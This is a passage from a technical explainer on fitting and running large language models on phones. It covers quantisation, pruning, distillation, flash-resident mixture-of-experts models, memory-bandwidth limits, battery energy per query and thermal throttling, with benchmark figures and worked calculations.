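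A developer with 6 gigabytes on an iPhone could consider a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, 14 billion at 2 bits, or 27 billion at 1 bit, each taking up about 4 gigabytes. The 8-billion model looks better than the 14-billion one. At 16 bits, it scores 71.2% on AIME, against 57.7% for the 14-billion model at 2 bits, and it is also ahead on MATH-500, general knowledge and programming. It could lose several points on AIME at 4 bits and still be ahead. Using 2 bits per weight helps when a model wouldn't otherwise fit in memory, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is the best use of a flagship phone's memory.

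The 27-billion-parameter model is harder to compare with the others because PrismML tested it on a different set of benchmarks. It scored 76.1 points, against 72.7 for a conventionally compressed version of the same model more than twice its size, so PrismML's training preserves much more of the model's ability than ordinary rounding does. PrismML's chief executive, Babak Hassibi, confirmed that Apple and other companies were testing the Bonsai models for speed, power use and performance, though he called the talks "very early".

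## Pruning, distillation and storing the model in flash

Quantisation alone cannot fit a frontier model into a phone. Eight gigabytes of DRAM can hold at most 16 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so a trillion-parameter model would have to lose more than 98% of its parameters. At 2 bits each, it would still have to lose almost 97%.

Halving a trillion-parameter model six times leaves about 16 billion parameters. The main pruning experiments of 2025 and 2026 halve a model only once or twice, and even that badly degrades some abilities.

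### Removing single weights

The simplest way to prune a model is to set its smallest weights to zero, since they usually contribute least to the result. SparseGPT, a method from 2023, prunes a model in a single pass and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones, much as GPTQ does for rounding errors.

Pruning scattered weights saves less memory than those weights took up, because the phone has to record which ones remain. In the common 2:4 pattern, developers drop two of every four neighbouring weights. At 4 bits each, four weights take up 16 bits. The remaining two take up 8 bits, plus 2 bits each to record their positions, for a total of 12, so removing half the weights makes the file only a quarter smaller. The processor also needs software that can skip the removed weights, such as the program for Apple's graphics processors in *metalSPARSE* (2026).

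Krause (2026) combined this kind of pruning with very coarse rounding in *Millie 2*, a phone version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is a mixture of experts with 177 billion parameters. In the smaller of Millie 2's two editions, Krause took each group of 128 expert weights, kept only the signs of the 64 largest and set the other 64 to zero. Krause then retrained the scale factors, one per group, on about 100 million tokens of text, whereas training a model from scratch takes trillions.

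The compressed model solved 84.3% of problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, against 91.2% for the original. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 82% to 72%. The largest drop, from 73.0% to 58.4%, was on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Some of this loss comes from rounding, because the step that zeroes half the weights also gives the remaining weights in each group the same magnitude.

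### Removing channels and layers

Developers can avoid the gaps by removing whole rows and columns of weights. Much of a language model consists of feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately after the model has compared it with earlier ones. In simplified form, a block computes

F(x) = σ(x W₁) W₂

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is a fixed function that acts on each number in between. Each column of W₁ feeds one row of W₂. Deleting such a pair, known as a channel, makes both tables smaller, and any processor can run what is left as an ordinary small model. To decide which channels to delete, developers often train an on-off switch for each one. They can also delete whole layers, starting with those whose output differs least from their input.

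After pruning a model, developers usually retrain it at length. The best-known examples are Sheared LLaMA (2023) and Nvidia's Minitron (2024). In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with their own method, developed mostly at Apple. For the comparison, they cut a larger model down to 3 billion parameters and retrained it with help from a 12-billion-parameter model. They also compared the retrained model with a 3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch.

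After pruning and retraining, the model performed much more like an ordinary small model than like one three times its size. It was somewhat better than the small model at programming, with an average score of 37.7% against 34.3%, and slightly better on the general-knowledge test MMLU, with 62.8% against 61.8%. It was worse at planning how to use software tools, scoring 17.5% against 25.2%. A full 9-billion-parameter model scored 44.2%, 67.8% and 46.5% on the same three measures.

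### Removing experts

In a mixture of experts, a router picks a few experts for each token, and its choices give developers a way to find the experts they can spare. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, present a method from the chip company Cerebras and the University of Calgary. They run sample text through the model and give each expert j a score:

S(j) = the average of g(j) × ‖f(j)‖ over the tokens that the router sends to expert j

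Here f(j) is the expert's output, ‖f(j)‖ is the size of that output, and g(j) is the weight the router gives it. The average covers only the tokens that used the expert, so an expert used for one token in a thousand can still score highly. The method removes the experts with the lowest scores and needs no retraining.

Lasby and colleagues tried this on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The table shows its scores in percent.

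| Test | Original | 25% of experts removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, average | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |
| Using tools over several turns | 35.5 | 26.3 | 16.4 |

Pruning half of Kimi-K2's experts left it able to program but cut its score on a test of tool use in longer exchanges by more than half. That loss isn't inevitable, since pruning a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model built for programming lowered its score on the same test only from 38.0% to 37.1%.

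The results of pruning depend heavily on the sample text used to choose which experts to remove. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of programming examples, programming scores collapsed, in some cases to zero. Pruning works best when the developer knows what the model will be used for, but a phone's owner may ask the model about anything.

*Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) tested the method on five real tasks at the web-hosting company Hostinger, with 2,000 examples of each. With half its experts removed, Qwen3-30B lost only one point of accuracy at telling whether a website description mentioned colours or fonts. But its score for writing marketing emails dropped from 70.2 to 45.2, and the share of its short domain-name descriptions that passed review fell from 93.5% to 71.3%. Removing a quarter of the experts did no measurable harm to the emails but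 lowered the pass rate for domain-name descriptions by 13 points.

Around nine-tenths of the points lost on email came from answers that broke the required format. Some were not valid code, some did not display properly on a phone, and some never stopped. An assistant that operates apps could fail in the same ways, because an app cannot act on a malformed command even if the assistant chose a sensible action.

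As with quantisation, standard tests can hide the damage from pruning. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite one study in which multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 92–97% after pruning while scores for mathematics and code collapsed. In another, pruned models recognised the right answer but failed to write it on 12% of questions in English and 34–50% in other languages.

Removing half of Qwen3-30B's experts leaves about 16 billion parameters, including those every token uses. Pruning can therefore make a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a phone, although keeping every expert at 2 bits per weight would take about as much memory.

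It cannot do the same for Kimi-K2, which has more than 500 billion parameters left after losing half its experts. Removing more experts would not be enough. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so even if developers kept only as many experts as one token needs, it would be twice the size that fits in 8 gigabytes. They would have to shrink the experts or use fewer per token, and then retrain the model.

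### Training a small model from a large one

Distillation leaves the large model (the teacher) unchanged and trains a small one (the student) to imitate it. Both models read the same text. At each point the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too". The teacher might give "hot" a probability of 70%, "salty" 20% and "thin" 10%. If the next word in the original text is "hot", ordinary training treats the other two as mistakes. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities that they are also reasonable answers, and roughly how likely each one is. It therefore gets more information from each token and can learn from less text.

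Developers often measure the gap between the two models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the student gives the three words 50%, 30% and 20%, then D = 0.7 ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.085. It would be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly.

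The teacher can generate the training text, or the student can generate it while the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step. Using the student's text lets it learn from the situations its own mistakes lead to. A cruder kind of distillation trains the student only on the teacher's finished answers, without probabilities.

Most AI models that run on phones are small from the start. Apple's earlier on-device model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and the smallest Gemma and Llama models all have between 1 and 4 billion parameters. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* says that improvements in such models did more than better chips to make AI on phones practical.

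A student model can also be designed for the phone, whereas a pruned model keeps much of the original model's design. The same survey cites research in which models with fewer than a billion parameters did better with many narrow layers than with a few wide ones. Apple designed its 2025 phone model to share parts of its KV cache and trained it to work with 2-bit weights, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

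Developers can combine pruning and distillation. Hou and colleagues mention Meta's Llama 3.2 as a small model made from a larger one by pruning followed by distillation. This works best when the two models are fairly close in size. If shrinking the model means removing 98% of its weights, starting from the remaining 2% has little advantage over training a new model from scratch.

### Who could make a phone-sized Gemini

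Baker's "pruned down version" of a leading model would therefore probably be a student of that model, with new weights. It might have the same name and answer in a similar way, but it would store far fewer facts. Apple warned in its 2025 report that its small model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

Pruning a model requires its weights, so only the owner can do it unless the owner releases them. Outsiders can buy answers from a closed model and train a student model on them, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. A phone-sized version of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini therefore needs the agreement of the company that would lose revenue if customers used it instead of the original.

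Google has agreed to let Apple distill Gemini. The DeepLearning.AI article *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all of Apple's 2026 models as distilled from Gemini. It quotes Apple's vice-president of AI, Amar Subramanya, who called them "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". This explains much of what Apple meant by "leveraging the technologies" behind Gemini.

OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose from such a deal than Google does because they depend more on subscriptions and token fees. Even so, some frontier companies may be planning phone versions of their models, if Qualcomm's Cristiano Amon is right that they want to run a 100-billion-parameter model on phones by 2028. If they refused, others could still compress open-weight models such as Qwen and Kimi, as Krause did, and the free model on the phone would come from a rival.

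### Choosing the weights to suit the prompt

Apple's larger phone model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, grew out of Instruction-Following Pruning, a method that Hou and colleagues tested. Ordinary pruning removes the same weights for every user and question, while this method keeps all the weights in storage and selects which ones to use based on the prompt.

In the 2025 experiments, a separate model with 302 million parameters used the prompt to score every channel in the feed-forward blocks. The main model then ran with only the highest-scoring channels, using 3 billion parameters in total. It kept the same channels for the whole answer, whereas a normal mixture of experts selects experts again at every token.

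Hou and colleagues trained the two models together in two stages. They first split ordinary text into chunks and used each chunk to choose the weights for predicting the next one. Then they trained on several million examples of instructions with good answers, using each instruction to choose the weights.

| Test | 3B, trained from scratch | 9B, using 3B per prompt | 12B, using 3B per prompt | Full 9B |
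|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, average | 34.3 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 44.2 |
| MATH | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU | 61.8 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Planning tool use | 25.2 | 45.4 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general instructions) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 38.6 |

Using 3 billion of its parameters, the 9-billion-parameter model closed most of the gap between the small model and the full one in programming and mathematics, but only about a third of it on general instructions. Starting from a 12-billion-parameter model instead improved results slightly on most tests but worsened them on tool planning.

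Questions about computer science used many of the same weights as programming tasks, while questions about history used rather different ones. The layers nearest the input used much the same weights for everything. When Hou and colleagues chose the weights once for a whole task, such as writing Python, accuracy fell very little. A phone that keeps getting similar requests might therefore not need to change which weights it uses very often.

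The speed tests ran on graphics processors with plenty of fast memory. Choosing and loading the weights took about a tenth of a second, but this did not include reading them from a phone's flash storage.

### Apple's 20 billion parameters in flash

AFM 3 Core Advanced applies the idea to blocks of weights, which Apple calls experts, and to a larger model. It handles a request as follows:

1. The phone keeps the full set of 20 billion parameters in flash storage.
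2. Shared experts, which every request uses, stay in DRAM.
3. A small, dense part of the model reads the prompt and selects further experts. The feature that made the request determines how many parameters to use, from 1 billion to 4 billion.
4. The phone copies the selected experts from flash into DRAM, where they join the shared ones to form an ordinary small model.
5. The model writes its answer, and from time to time it selects a new set of experts.

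Apple selects experts for the prompt because it considers flash too slow to swap them at every token. Suppose the model uses 3 billion parameters at 2 bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes. Reading them from flash at 5 gigabytes per second would take 0.15 seconds, so a model that loaded a new set for every token could generate fewer than 7 tokens per second. If it kept the same set for 32 tokens, reading would take less than 5 milliseconds per token. Shared experts reduce the reading time further because they don't need to be read again.

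*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) found that Apple's model changes which experts it uses about every 32 tokens. Julien Simon, who writes the newsletter The AI Realist, ran the model on a MacBook Pro and recorded what the computer read from storage and how much memory it used, without opening the model's files. The experts are stored in a 4.95-gigabyte file, which works out to about 2 bits for each of the 20 billion parameters, a figure Apple has not published.

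At that size the whole model could just about fit in an iPhone's DRAM, but it would take up more than 40% of it. On a computer, Simon measured only 2.0 gibibytes (about 2.1 gigabytes) in use shortly after a long request, and separate safety models accounted for a third of that. A comparable open-weight model, run in the usual way, used about 15. Apple's design leaves most of the computer's memory free for other apps, though the amounts may differ on an iPhone.

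Simon also gave Apple's model and three others the same 20 mathematics problems, and Apple's finished last. Twenty problems are too few for a precise ranking, but Apple's guide for developers also lists basic mathematics, code and logical reasoning as "capabilities to avoid". It recommends the on-device model for jobs such as summarising and classifying text. Apple's model therefore falls well short of the one Baker had in mind, which would have "like a 115 IQ".

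There is little other evidence about its quality. Apple promised in June to publish a technical report with benchmarks later in the summer, but in late October Simon was still working from a few sentences of description. The 2025 experiments tested nothing as extreme as using 1 billion of 20 billion parameters, so they cannot show how much Apple gained from the extra weights. Simon instead calculates the benefit in memory, finding that Apple's 20-billion-parameter model uses about as much memory on a Mac as a 4-billion-parameter model.

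### Much larger models in flash

Apple's model takes up only a small part of a phone's storage, and others have tried to run much larger models the same way. How fast these models run depends on how much data the phone has to read for each token.

A dense model is the worst case for running from flash because generating each token requires all of the model's weights. *Lever* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B took 1.08 seconds per token when run from flash on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone from 2024. The phone spent 91% of that time waiting for storage. Qwen3-14B took 2.1 seconds per token.

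Wang and colleagues reduced the wait with speculative decoding. A small draft model kept in DRAM predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together, so one reading of the large model's weights can yield several tokens. This helps on a phone for much the same reason that batching helps in a data centre. Their version was 2.9 times as fast on average as plain reading from flash, which would still leave an 8-billion-parameter model generating fewer than 3 tokens per second.

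A mixture of experts needs only a fraction of its weights for each token. In March, Willison (2026) described how Dan Woods, a programmer, used ideas from Apple's 2023 paper "LLM in a flash" to run Qwen3.5-397B at about 5.5 tokens per second on a MacBook with 48 gigabytes of memory. Willison also reported that, less than a week later, another developer had the same model running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

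That slow result is close to what would be expected. The model uses 17 billion parameters per token. If the iPhone version was as compressed as the one on Woods's MacBook, which took 120 gigabytes, each token needed about 5 gigabytes of weights, which take a second to read from flash.

Krause's Millie 2 is much faster. Its main edition ran at 14.1 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro. This edition stores most of its expert weights in 3 bits each and takes up 56.3 gigabytes of flash.

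| Model | Parameters, total and per token | Phone | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion, all used | OnePlus 12 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion, all used | OnePlus 12 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion, 17 billion used | iPhone | 0.6 |
| Millie 2, main edition | 177 billion, 6.7 billion used | REDMAGIC 12 Pro | 9.6 |
| Millie 2, main edition | 177 billion, 6.7 billion used | iPhone 18 Pro | 14.1 |
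| Millie 2, smaller edition | 177 billion, 6.7 billion used | iPhone 18 Pro | 16.9 |

The iPhone speeds for Millie 2 were measured over runs of only about 100 tokens. Over a run of 8,192 tokens, the main edition averaged 8.8 tokens per second. Its total size also makes the result look a little more impressive than it is, because 51 billion of the parameters are in lookup tables, and each token needs only a few rows of them.

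Much of the speed comes from how Millie 2 handles its experts. Each of its 48 layers has 512 experts and uses 10 for each token. The phone keeps 32 per layer in DRAM. While one layer is computing, the software predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts fetching any that are missing. It also gives a bonus to experts already in DRAM, so it fetches a missing one only if that expert seems clearly better. The next layer then selects its 10 from those available.

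In Krause's tests, the bonus reduced the typical number of missing experts from five per layer to one. Each expert takes up about 1.9 megabytes, so the phone reads about 90 megabytes per token instead of 450. At 5 gigabytes per second, that takes 18 milliseconds instead of 90, and much of the reading happens while the processor is busy with other work.

Apple's claim that flash is too slow for swapping experts at every token is therefore too strong, at least for software that can use second-best experts. But Krause's method keeps about 5.5 gigabytes of weights in DRAM, several times what Simon measured for Apple's model. Krause could give most of the phone's memory to a single program, whereas Apple needs an assistant that can stay in memory while the owner uses other apps.

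Restricting the choice of experts did surprisingly little harm. The main edition scored 90.5% on LiveCodeBench, against 91.2% for the original model, and 78.4% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.6%. On Terminal-Bench it fell further, from 73.0% to 68.5%. Krause ran most of these tests on data-centre chips that imitated the phone's restrictions, then checked that the phone's predictions closely matched those from the chips. In one test on an iPhone, the model completed 45 of 70 tasks in a web browser, compared with 43 for the original running on a server.

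Krause also moved most of the KV cache into flash. The phone keeps a compact index of the whole conversation in DRAM, uses it to find the passages that matter for the next token, and fetches their keys and values from flash. For a million tokens, this reduces the DRAM used by the cache from 13.5 gigabytes to as little as 0.6. With a fan cooling it, the iPhone generated 9.9 tokens per second while answering a question about a document of that length.

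This weakens Ben Thompson's argument that phones lack the memory for the long contexts that reasoning requires. Time is still a problem, because Krause had processed the document beforehand and loaded the saved result. Processing all of it at 60.6 tokens per second, the phone's speed near the end of the document, would take four and a half hours.

Millie 2, whose main edition keeps every expert, comes closer to Baker's prediction than any pruned model does. It is still well short of 30 tokens per second, and it depends on a parent model that uses few parameters for each token. Kimi-K2 uses 32 billion per token. Compressed as tightly as Millie 2, it would fill about 318 gigabytes of flash, more than many phones have, and each token would need 10 gigabytes of weights. Even with half of those weights already in DRAM, the phone would take about a second per token to read the rest from flash.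 Whether a future frontier model can run from a phone's flash will depend more on how many parameters its developer trains it to use for each token than on its total size.

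## Speed, battery and heat

Baker's forecast requires a phone to generate 30 to 60 tokens per second. Krause's 177-billion-parameter model reached 14 tokens per second on a new iPhone and averaged 9 over a long answer. Smaller models run faster, but memory speed, battery capacity and the amount of heat the case can shed limit every model on a phone.

### The memory ceiling

To write one token, a phone reads every active weight once. Its speed therefore has a ceiling:

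tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Hazy Research puts the iPhone 16 Pro's memory bandwidth at 60 gigabytes per second, about what Cai and colleagues measured on Android phones. At that bandwidth, a phone can read 2 gigabytes of weights per token when generating 30 tokens per second, or 1 gigabyte when generating 60. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the model can have up to 4 billion active parameters at 30 tokens per second and 2 billion at 60.

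Apple (2026) says the A20 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 18 Pro, has 50% more memory bandwidth than the previous year's A19 Pro, but doesn't give either chip's bandwidth. According to Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine*, the increase fits leaks that the connection to memory has widened from 64 bits to 96. At 9,600 million transfers per second, a typical speed for the best phone DRAM, a 64-bit connection would carry about 77 gigabytes per second and a 96-bit connection about 115.

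| Phone | Bandwidth | Active parameters at 30 tokens/s | At 60 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 60 GB/s | 4.0 billion | 2.0 billion |
| iPhone 17 Pro (estimate) | 77 GB/s | 5.1 billion | 2.6 billion |
| iPhone 18 Pro (estimate) | 115 GB/s | 7.7 billion | 3.8 billion |

These figures assume 4 bits per weight, and 2 bits would double them. They also count only the time spent reading weights. The model has to read its KV cache for every token too, so it slows down as the conversation gets longer. Llama 3.2-3B has about 1.6 gigabytes of weights at 4 bits, which gives a ceiling of 37 tokens per second on the iPhone 16 Pro. After 8,000 tokens, the cache adds 0.92 gigabytes and the ceiling drops to 24 tokens per second.

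Some model designs slow down much less as the prompt grows. Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette* compares two very small IBM models on a Galaxy S26 Ultra. When the prompt grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the model with the ordinary design kept 34% of its writing speed. The other, which uses a fixed-size record instead of a growing cache in most of its layers, kept 78%.

### Long prompts and speculative decoding

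Arithmetic speed, rather than memory bandwidth, limits how fast a phone can process a long prompt. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a 3-billion-parameter model performs about 6 trillion operations on a 1,000-token prompt. An NPU that performs 15 trillion operations per second needs at least 0.4 seconds to do this, while reading the weights once at 60 gigabytes per second takes only 0.025 seconds.

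When the same model writes a single token, the arithmetic takes less than a thousandth of a second, but reading the weights from memory still takes 0.025 seconds. Qualcomm's *Why agentic AI needs a completely different mobile architecture* (2026) advertises up to 50% faster prompt processing for 4-bit models on the company's latest NPU, which would help an agent that reads much more than it writes.

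Speculative decoding, which Wang and colleagues used to speed up models in flash, uses some of that spare arithmetic during writing. Suppose a draft model with 300 million parameters guesses four tokens, and a 4-billion-parameter model checks them in a single pass. If each guess has a 70% chance of being right, the phone gets an average of 2.8 tokens per round, including one from the larger model. In each round the phone reads 2.6 gigabytes, 2 for the large model and 0.6 for the draft model's four passes. At 60 gigabytes per second, the maximum speed rises from 30 tokens per second to 64.

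With a 40% chance per guess, it rises only to 38. Speculative decoding therefore works best on predictable text, such as routine code. It also helps a mixture of experts less than a dense model, because the tokens the phone checks together may need different experts. And the phone spends energy on wrong guesses.

### How fast phones are when cool

In August, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reported speed tests of small models on the iPhone 17 Pro. Liquid AI ran the tests with llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models, on versions with about 4 bits per weight or fewer. Each model had to process a 1,024-token prompt and write 256 tokens. Of the 41 versions in the benchmark, 33 ran successfully on the phone.

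| Model | Parameters used per token | Time for the whole test | 256 tokens ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | about 1 billion | 2.9 s | 88 per second |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 1.5 of 8.5 billion | 5.7 s | 45 per second |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 8.0 s | 32 per second |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | about 3 billion | 21.4 s | 12 per second |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | about 7 billion | 26.7 s | 10 per second |

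The last column slightly understates the writing speed because the time includes processing the prompt. Nanbeige, for example, writes 14 tokens per second. Even so, the three fastest models in the table reach Baker's range. The dense 7-billion-parameter model and two 9-billion-parameter models that took more than 25 seconds are far below it.

Memory use ranged from 0.4 gigabytes for the smallest models to 6.9 gigabytes for the 9-billion-parameter models. LFM2.5-2.6B used 2.3 gigabytes and Nanbeige used 4.0 gigabytes, which partly explains why the two run at such different speeds despite having similar parameter counts. If the phone had to read all 4 gigabytes of Nanbeige for each token, the estimated memory bandwidth would allow only 19 tokens per second.

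Liquid AI also tested the Galaxy S26 Ultra, where LFM2.5-8B-A1B generated text 2.4 times as fast as Qwen3.5-4B. Based on the memory ceiling, the ratio would be about 2.7, since the Liquid model uses 1.5 billion parameters per token and the Qwen model uses 4 billion. But the Liquid model's memory use peaked at about 5.7 gigabytes, because the phone had to hold all of the model's experts in memory.

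Liquid AI makes the LFM models in these tests and benefits when they do well, although Artificial Analysis has checked the company's method. A more important limitation is that the software waits until the phone is cool and idle before each timed run, according to Liquid AI's *Pipette at a Glance*. The results therefore show how fast a phone answers a first question but give little indication of its speed on the twentieth in a row.

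Even the faster speeds are slow for reasoning models. Artificial Analysis calculates that a 64,000-token answer would take about twenty minutes at 55 tokens per second. When it limited models to what they could write in one minute, Nanbeige got about 850 tokens and usually used them up before it finished reasoning. Baker's range is comfortable for a model that answers immediately, but a user could wait several minutes for one that reasons first.

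### How many answers fit in a battery

Hazy Research, working with the cloud company Together AI, measured Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro. At 4 bits per weight, the phone drew 9.5 watts and took 36.8 seconds per query. Energy is power multiplied by time:

9.5 watts × 36.8 seconds ≈ 350 joules per query

The version of the iPhone 18 Pro with a SIM tray has a 4,056 milliamp-hour battery, according to Tom's Guide's *The iPhone 18 Pro may be faster*. At about 3.9 volts, the battery stores 15.8 watt-hours, or 57,000 joules, which is enough for about 160 such queries if the phone does nothing else. The iPhone 16 Pro's battery holds about 14 watt-hours, enough for about 145.

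The Hazy Research figures need some caution, because the same table lists a 16-bit version of the model whose weights alone would fill all 8 gigabytes of the phone's memory. But other tests give results of the same order of magnitude. *LLM Inference at the Edge* reports that an iPhone 16 Pro used 5% of its charge to write 20 answers of 819 tokens with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, or 400 answers per charge. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the phone has to read nearly three times as much data per token, which suggests about 150 answers per charge. *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that 20 sample conversations used between 6% and 25% of a phone's battery in under 15 minutes, or 80 to 330 conversations per charge.

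Battery life is not much of an obstacle for someone who asks ten questions a day. Ten queries at 350 joules each use about 6% of the iPhone 18 Pro's charge. Asking a cloud model also takes power, because the screen and radio are on while the user waits. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one text-editing test, a phone drew at least 38% more power when it ran the model itself than when it used the cloud.

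Longer tasks change the result. At 60 gigabytes per second, the iPhone could have written at most about 1,100 tokens in 36.8 seconds, so each token used at least 0.32 joules. The table applies that minimum to some other tasks, ignoring the energy needed to read their prompts.

| Task | Tokens written | Energy | Share of the iPhone 18 Pro's charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120-word email summary | 160 | 50 J | 0.1% |
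| Hazy Research query | up to 1,100 | 350 J | 0.6% |
| Long reasoning | 16,000 | 5,100 J | 9% |
| Agent fixing a software bug | 80,000 | 26,000 J | 45% |

The last row is the earlier example of an agent that calls its model 40 times. Two such jobs would nearly empty the battery. Hazy Research's own agent tests, on a Mac with larger models, used between 3,000 and 16,000 joules per task. A 16,000-joule task would use more than a quarter of an iPhone 18 Pro's charge.

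An agent that works in the background all day would also drain the battery quickly. Apple says the iPhone 18 Pro Max lasts up to 30 hours in typical use. Its battery holds about 21 watt-hours, so the phone draws an average of about 0.7 watts. If an agent ran a model for six minutes of every hour at 9.5 watts, it would add an average of 0.95 watts and cut battery life from 30 hours to less than 13. Running the model continuously would empty the battery in a little over two hours.

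### Heat arrives before the battery runs out

Nearly all the electricity a processor uses turns into heat. A phone has no fan, and according to Zou and colleagues, its back should stay below 42°C to be comfortable to hold. As a phone approaches its temperature limits, the system slows the processor and sometimes the memory.

*LLM Inference at the Edge* tested how soon heat slows a phone down. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 4 bits wrote the same long essay 20 times in a room at about 22°C, with a one-second pause between essays. It began at 40.5 tokens per second, but by the third essay, less than a minute into the test, it had warmed up and slowed down. It averaged 25 tokens per second for most of the test. After about nine minutes the system reported that the phone was hot, and the speed settled at 23.7 tokens per second, 41.5% below the peak.

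A Galaxy S24 Ultra lost less speed but was slower to begin with, peaking at 12.2 tokens per second and settling at about 10.4. The system had sharply slowed the graphics chip in earlier runs, so the testers had to keep the screen off and process the prompt in small pieces to get through all 20 runs. They tested only one phone of each model, and both phones date from 2024.

The iPhone's results suggest a second ceiling:

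sustained tokens per second ≤ watts of heat the phone can shed ÷ joules per token

An iPhone 16 Pro that uses 5% of its 14-watt-hour battery in eleven minutes draws about 4 watts on average, including the screen. The battery reading is coarse, so this is only a rough estimate of the power the phone can sustain. At 0.32 joules per token, 4 watts would support about 12 tokens per second with the 4-billion-parameter model, although the phone's memory allows 30. To sustain 30 tokens per second on 4 watts, the phone could use no more than 0.13 joules per token.

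That is nearly within reach for smaller models. The Galaxy used about 0.15 joules per token when generating text with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A mixture-of-experts model that uses a similar number of parameters per token might therefore sustain the bottom of Baker's range on a phone with slightly better cooling. To sustain 60 tokens per second, the same phone would have to use much less energy per token.

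Phones can save energy by running models more slowly. Zou and colleagues, several of whom work at Huawei, found that phones run the NPU and memory at full speed by default while a model generates text. In their text-editing test, lower settings cut the power used by those two parts by 44% while keeping the speed above 10 tokens per second. One small model generated 40% more tokens per joule when it ran 20% slower.

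According to research, people read about 4.8 tokens per second on average and listen at 3.3. A phone that generates 10 tokens per second is therefore fast enough for a reply that the user reads as it appears. By this measure, Baker asked for more speed than a simple chatbot needs. But nobody reads most of what a reasoning model or an agent generates, and slower generation makes the user wait longer for the result.

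### Processor, graphics chip or NPU?

In Sha's *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone*, four phones ran Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a model of about 2 billion effective parameters, in the same Google app.

| Phone | Chip | Part used | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone Air | Apple A19 Pro | Graphics chip | 51.3 |
| iPhone Air | Apple A19 Pro | Main processor | 37.0 |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Graphics chip | 48.6 |
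| Vivo X300 Pro | MediaTek Dimensity 9500 | Graphics chip | 16.5 |
| Pixel 10 Pro Fold | Google Tensor G5 | Main processor | 10.4 |

Each run wrote only 256 tokens, so the phones had little time to heat up. The best two were well within Baker's range. Google's phone came last when running Google's model, partly because the app could use neither its graphics chip nor its AI processor (NPU). None of the Android phones used an NPU. MediaTek advertises its chip as capable of 100 trillion operations per second, but the app could not use the part of the chip that performs them.

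Developers have to write separate software for each chipmaker's NPU, and many don't. Liquid AI left NPUs out of its first results because none could run enough of the models. On Android, it used the main processor because no software for running models on the graphics chip was consistently faster. It advises against comparing its iPhone and Galaxy speeds because the phones and the software both differ.

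Phone makers mostly use the NPU for their built-in features. Zou and colleagues explain that it needs much less energy than the graphics chip, which also has to draw the screen. Argmax, a company that makes software for running speech models on devices, found the iPhone's graphics chip uncompetitive in speed and power use until the iPhone 17 made it a serious option. All three processors share the phone's memory, so when a model writes text, the choice between them affects speed less than it affects how long the phone can keep running.

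### Bigger batteries and better cooling

Baker expected phone batteries to suffer, and a larger battery is the obvious remedy. Tom's Guide reports that, among versions with a SIM tray, the iPhone 18 Pro's battery is 1.7% larger than its predecessor's and the Pro Max's is almost 12% larger. The Pro's increase accounts for only about three of the 160 Hazy Research queries. A much larger battery would make the phone heavier and would not reduce the heat.

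Cooling has improved more. In earlier iPhones, heat leaving the chip had to pass through the memory. In the A20 Pro, Apple moved the memory to the side and attached the chip directly to a vapour chamber, a flat sealed container in which evaporating liquid carries heat away. The chamber has three times the surface area of the previous one. Apple claims that sustained performance is up to 40% higher than the iPhone 17 Pro's and, as reported by Notebookcheck, double the iPhone 16 Pro's. Both figures are for performance in general. If the doubling applied fully to language models, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would settle at about 47 tokens per second instead of 24.

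Better cooling lets a phone sustain higher power, which drains the battery faster. At 9.5 watts, an iPhone 18 Pro would run for about 100 minutes. Faster memory also drains the battery faster unless it uses less energy per byte, because reading twice as many bytes per second otherwise takes about twice the power.

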